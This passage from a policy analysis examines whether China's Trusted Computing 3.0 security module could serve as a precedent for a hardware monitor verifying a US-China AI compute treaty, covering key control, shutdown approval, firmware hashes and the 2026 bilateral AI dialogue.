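| Both must approve each licence renewal | It can stop the chips by refusing | It can stop the chips by refusing |
| Any two of host, verifying state and a third party must approve a shutdown | It needs the third party's support | It needs the third party's support |

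A third party could prevent either state from deciding alone, but the states would have to find one they both considered independent and agree on what happens if it does not respond. A larger council would depend less on any one member, though the host might worry about a hostile majority.

The states could also let the host shut down its own hardware. The draft treaty requires operators to power off AI hardware when current methods can't give enough assurance about how it is used. Inspectors or other approved methods would then confirm that it stays off. A host could refuse, but its refusal would be visible, and no foreign government would need a key that could stop the host's computers.

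## Whether the Chinese precedent makes such a monitor acceptable

However well two states design a monitor, the host state still has to let it into its data centres. Trusted Computing 3.0 seems to offer some hope of this, because China already encourages operators to put a separate module above the main processor. The argument from that precedent has four premises:

1. China accepts a separate module that starts before the main processor and can overrule it.
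2. The module's form helps to explain this acceptance, so Chinese ownership is not the whole reason for it.
3. A treaty monitor could have the same form and stay under Chinese control.
4. A monitor under Chinese control could still send reports that a rival state could believe.

If all four are true, both states could accept a monitor modelled on the TPCM. This argument is a reconstruction that combines Shen's doctrine with proposals for verifying AI agreements, and it is not a Chinese negotiating position.

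The argument is interesting mainly for its claim about form. If ownership alone explained China's acceptance, the precedent would show only that China accepts security hardware it controls, which nobody doubted. The claims about control and belief are also in tension, because each power China keeps over the monitor gives the verifying state another reason to doubt the monitor's reports.

### China accepts the module in principle

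The best evidence of acceptance is the national standard for the TPCM and the rule for the electricity industry. A sceptic could reply that neither requires operators to install a TPCM, and that operators who have one can turn off its checks.

The argument can still hold despite these objections, because it requires only that Chinese officials accept some module with authority over the processor. If they thought that any such module meant an intolerable loss of control, they would hardly have approved a national standard for one.

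Standards committees and electricity regulators approved the TPCM for domestic use, but a treaty monitor would presumably need the approval of China's top leaders, with advice from diplomats and the military. These people may never have thought about the TPCM, and they don't have to follow a standards committee.

### Protecting an owner and reporting on one

The best evidence that form matters is that China already had alternatives. Chinese companies make TCMs and even TPMs, which could have satisfied a government that cared only about ownership. Shen and colleagues wanted a different architecture because they thought a chip that waits for the host's commands could not actively defend the host, an objection that would apply equally to a chip from any country.

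However, this comparison is between two kinds of Chinese module, so it shows only that Shen and colleagues prefer an active module to a passive one when China controls both. To show that a module's form matters even when China does not own it, we would need a case where China welcomed a foreign module that could stop the processor, and the TPCM is Chinese.

The module's purpose would also change under a treaty. Suppose someone installs altered firmware, with hash *f′*, on the example server. If the server belongs to a bank, that person is an intruder or a disobedient employee. The bank wants the module to find *f′*, and its staff will guard the module and keep the list of baseline values accurate. Under a treaty, the person may be following the host government's orders, in which case the operator wants *f′* to pass, and its staff have physical access to the server. A false alarm might waste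 an hour of work at the bank, but under a treaty it could cause a diplomatic dispute for the host state.

A defender of the precedent can reply that the host government isn't always the suspect. A government that means to keep a treaty has to make its companies keep it too, and in that role its interests are much like the bank's. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations at the May 2026 summit in Beijing discussed a protocol to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the strongest models. A module that reported to Beijing on Chinese companies could help with that.

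An innocent government might also want evidence that a rival would believe. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection of essays on AI in China and the United States, warns that governments increasingly risk mistaking a system failure for a hostile act, and may be unable to tell the two apart in a crisis. A host state with a believable record of what its computers did could defend itself against a false accusation.

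These are good reasons for a government to want a monitor that reports abroad, but they are not the reasons behind the TPCM. China might accept such a monitor on its merits, but the TPCM would then have little influence on the decision.

### Two readings of the sovereignty argument

Shen and colleagues want an independent module partly because a foreign manufacturer may control a Chinese computer's processor. A verifying state could use the same reasoning to request an independent monitor, since it too has to rely on computers that someone else built and runs. Chinese negotiators could still refuse, but they would find it hard to call the request unreasonable without undermining the case for the TPCM.

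The same reasoning also supports refusing such a monitor. If it is dangerous for a foreign processor company to have power over a server, it is at least as dangerous for a foreign government to have it. Shen's comparison with the immune system fits refusal better than acceptance, since an immune system recognises and attacks what is foreign.

Together, the two readings give a state reason to want a module in its rival's computers and to refuse one in its own. American officials could reason the same way. The obvious solution is an exchange, in which each state accepts an unwelcome monitor so that it can install one in the other's data centres. But states made similar bargains over nuclear weapons long before Trusted Computing 3.0 existed, so the case for an exchange does not depend on the Chinese precedent.

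Yao and colleagues (2026), in *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report on trends in AI governance, find at least minimal agreement between the major powers on classifying risks and evaluating models, but sharp differences over technological sovereignty, cross-border data flows and supply chain security. A foreign monitoring chip would involve all three areas of dispute.

Yao and colleagues see more room for what they call "interface-type cooperation", in which countries keep their own systems but agree on technical standards for connecting them, such as data formats and evaluation tools. A common format for a monitor's signed reports would fit this idea well. The format would let each state read the other's reports, but it would not give either state a reason to believe them.

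### How much control China could keep

A treaty could let China largely decide the module's design and algorithms, as long as the verifying state received the complete design and could examine finished devices.

China would have to give up other powers. No Chinese organisation could keep a copy of the monitor's signing key. Both states would have to agree on the baseline values, and some reports would have to leave the country.

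Whether this still counts as domestic control depends on what the phrase means. China could no longer change the monitor alone, but it could keep a veto over changes by anyone else. That veto would address the fear that a foreign government might secretly reprogram the module or use it to shut down Chinese computers. It might even meet Zhang and colleagues' test of "real control".

A veto works badly in an emergency, though. If researchers find a serious flaw in the agreed firmware, the host needs to install a corrected version at once. A rival that had to approve the new hash first could leave Chinese servers exposed just by delaying its answer.

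The treaty could let the host install the correction immediately and give the verifying state a fixed period to examine it, but the host could cheat during that period. The data centre in the earlier example performs 4 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach the limit of 10^25 operations in about 29 days, so a 30-day period would be long enough for a forbidden training run. A seven-day period would allow only about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a quarter of the limit, but the host could continue the same run in later emergencies unless the treaty restricted how often it could use the exception.

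The two states could also divide control by component. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could make the tamper-resistant enclosures for the other's AI chips, giving each a strong motive to build enclosures the other could not defeat. They advise against exchanging guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in one could let its maker restrict the other side's chips.

This division suits the Chinese doctrine unusually well, because China would supply the processor that could control a Chinese server and a rival would supply the enclosure around it. It is probably the most promising way to reconcile a treaty monitor with domestic control, although China would need to be sure that the foreign enclosure could not send out data or disable the processor.

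### What would make a Chinese monitor believable

A verifying state might not have to reject a monitor just because its design was Chinese. Aarne and Petrie think outsiders can check some parts of an existing device fairly well, including its software and the logical design of its processor. Chinese engineers could publish these for a TPCM and justify each choice to foreign reviewers. Physical defences are harder to judge, so Aarne and Petrie think the two sides may need to design the enclosure together.

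They also explain why commercial security modules may not be good enough. Manufacturers usually design them to resist attackers weaker than a state, hurry to release them before competitors do, and tie the security functions closely to their own processors. Huawei's Kunpeng servers tie security functions to the processor in this way.

Even a published design can arouse suspicion. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. A foreign government might have similar doubts about Chinese algorithms, and China about American ones.

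If no review could settle such doubts, Aarne and Petrie suggest pairing two security processors, one from each bloc. The device might lock if their outputs differed. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device unless the blocs were working together. Aarne and Petrie think the added cost might be bearable, for example if security rose from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost.

The lock would let either state stop the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A device that only reported the mismatch would avoid this danger. Either version would still require China to accept a foreign processor on the path to its AI chips. This design would be more credible than a purely Chinese one, but the TPCM is a much weaker precedent for it.

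### Four versions of the module

Changing one feature of the module at a time helps to show which premises are weak.

The first version is a Chinese-built TPCM that reports only to the Chinese government. It only requires China to accept a separate module, and the evidence suggests that China does. The module could help the government find a company secretly breaking a treaty, but another state would learn nothing from it directly.

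In the second version, the same module also sends agreed hashes abroad. The maker, location and design stay the same, so this is the clearest test of whether the module would still be accepted if it reported to a rival. Each report could reveal very little. If both states already know the approved firmware's hash, a matching report shows the verifying state only that the server is running that firmware.

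A large set of such reports could also show how many servers the data centre had, when they restarted, and which were still running old firmware with a known flaw. This would help anyone planning a cyberattack. The danger is real enough that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which records unofficial talks between former officials and experts, recommends that the two countries agree not to attack each other's AI data centres. The module could reduce the risk by sending delayed totals instead of a report for each server.

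China might well accept this version for a small group of unimportant servers. But the reports would be weak evidence unless the verifying state had examined the module and knew that China couldn't forge its signatures.

The third version is a foreign-built module in a Chinese data centre. It keeps the form of the TPCM but removes domestic ownership, so it tests whether China would accept the form alone. China would probably refuse. In July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip, an ordinary commercial product with no treaty role. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that Chinese commentators expected further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If so, China would be asked to accept foreign monitoring hardware while it was trying to remove other foreign hardware.

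Participants in the unofficial talks recommended safeguards for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, to stop a system's own provider from stealing data or degrading performance. Those are the two main dangers of a rival's monitor. Experts from both countries endorsed the recommendation, so they might also be able to agree on safeguards for a foreign module.

The fourth version is a TPCM-like module in an American data centre. Google already uses a separate module, Titan, that holds back the processor, so Americans wouldn't object to the form itself. If the module were Chinese-built or reported to Beijing, the US government would have the same reasons to refuse it as China has in the third case. A treaty would need the consent of both hosts, and a Chinese doctrine is no evidence that the United States would consent.

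| Module | Premise it tests | Host state's likely response | Value to the verifying state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-built, reporting only to Beijing | China accepts a separate module | Accepts it in principle | Very little |
| The same module, also sending agreed hashes abroad | Acceptance extends to reporting to a rival, and a Chinese-controlled monitor can be believed | Uncertain, perhaps yes for a small trial | Low until it has examined the module and its keys |
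| Foreign-built, in a Chinese data centre | The form is acceptable without Chinese ownership | Probably refuses | Higher, if the host cannot tamper with it |
| TPCM-like, in an American data centre | The reasoning also applies to the United States | Accepts its own module, probably refuses a Chinese one | For China, the same doubts in reverse |

### What the two governments have agreed to discuss

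Official talks haven't gone far enough for either government to need to choose between these versions. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (19 May 2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at their Beijing summit to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. An earlier official round took place in Geneva in May 2024.

The first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations followed in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American proposal at those talks and notes that the talks excluded chip export controls. This may have made progress easier, but it left out the hardware dispute that would probably matter most for a treaty monitor.

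After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the Chinese statement on the summit as light on details. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) pointed out that the American fact sheet did not define an incident. The next round of talks, due in November, had not taken place by 17 November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

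In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let both sides share practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A hardware monitor would therefore have no agreed limit to check.

The Chinese and American governments also disagree about the institutions that might supervise such a monitor. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. Kratsios wasn't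 discussing monitoring hardware, but his position seems hard to reconcile with a Chinese-controlled module in American data centres. It would also make it difficult to create the international body that Aarne and Petrie think would eventually have to approve a common design and oversee its manufacture.

Some Chinese scholars have written about verification in more detail. In the Tsinghua collection, Sun Chenghao says that AI in nuclear weapons systems is harder to discuss because verification is difficult and trust is lacking. On military questions, Sun would build on principles the two countries already share before attempting deeper technical cooperation.

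Qi Haotian of Peking University, in the same collection, proposes a narrow channel for checking whether a dangerous AI anomaly is real, local, disguised or still spreading. The two sides would quickly exchange a short form giving the time of the event, the sectors affected, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain it. This would be useful in a crisis, but each state would report on itself, so a dishonest government could lie on the form.

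Dong Ting of Tsinghua comes closer to proposing machine-made evidence that another country could check, by suggesting compatible labels for AI-generated images. Either country could use the labels to check where an image came from and whether anyone had changed it. The technical problem partly resembles attestation, although a label reveals much less than a report from inside a data centre. None of the collection's five essays discusses monitoring hardware or trusted computing.

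Participants in the unofficial US–China talks came closest to addressing hardware when they recommended considering technological tools for tracing supply chains. Such tools could help find missing AI chips but wouldn't show what the chips were computing. For AI models, the participants thought compatible evaluation methods were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards.

### Experience, vocabulary and consent

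Even if the full argument fails, the precedent can be useful in three more modest ways, though some are better supported than others.

The precedent's most secure benefit is engineering experience. A joint team designing an AI monitor would benefit from what Chinese engineers have learned by building the TPCM, whatever the Chinese government thought about treaties. But these engineers have mostly tried to protect a machine's owner, so they would need to do new work on making a monitor that resists the owner.

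The two sides could begin a joint test without sharing anything secret. Each could bring a server with its own security module and help the other's engineers try to start it with altered firmware. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends including more technical experts in unofficial talks. Camp and Bachman work at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and propose a role for its Cooperative Monitoring Center, which might be a suitable setting for the test.

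The precedent also gives the two countries some shared technical vocabulary. Engineers in both use hashes, roots of trust and signed measurements, and they could agree that the example server's register should hold P3 without disputing a translation. Political terms are less reliable, and participants in the unofficial talks noted that 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". According to Stan, Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the same dialogue as being about "artificial intelligence".

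"Trusted" and "controllable" could cause worse confusion. If both governments promised to use a "trusted and controllable" monitor, each might assume it would control the monitor. A treaty would need to specify who holds each key, who approves each baseline value and who receives each report.

As evidence of political consent, the precedent is weak, because China had good reasons to develop the TPCM whether or not it would ever let a module report to a rival. Suppose an observer initially gives a 20% chance that China would accept a Chinese-built module that sends hashes abroad. The observer thinks that a China willing to accept it would have had a 90% chance of developing something like the TPCM, and that an unwilling China would have had an 80% chance. After learning that the TPCM exists, the observer should raise the estimate to

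(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

The numbers are only illustrative. The estimate would rise much further only if China would have been unlikely to develop the module while unwilling to accept such a monitor. That is hard to believe, because its fear of foreign processors gave it a separate reason to develop the module.

A small trial would be much better evidence than the precedent. China could let a few civilian servers send signed hashes to an American laboratory, and the United States could do the same in return. If China refused even though the servers held nothing secret and Chinese engineers had built the module, the problem would be the foreign recipient, and a different chip design would be unlikely to solve it.
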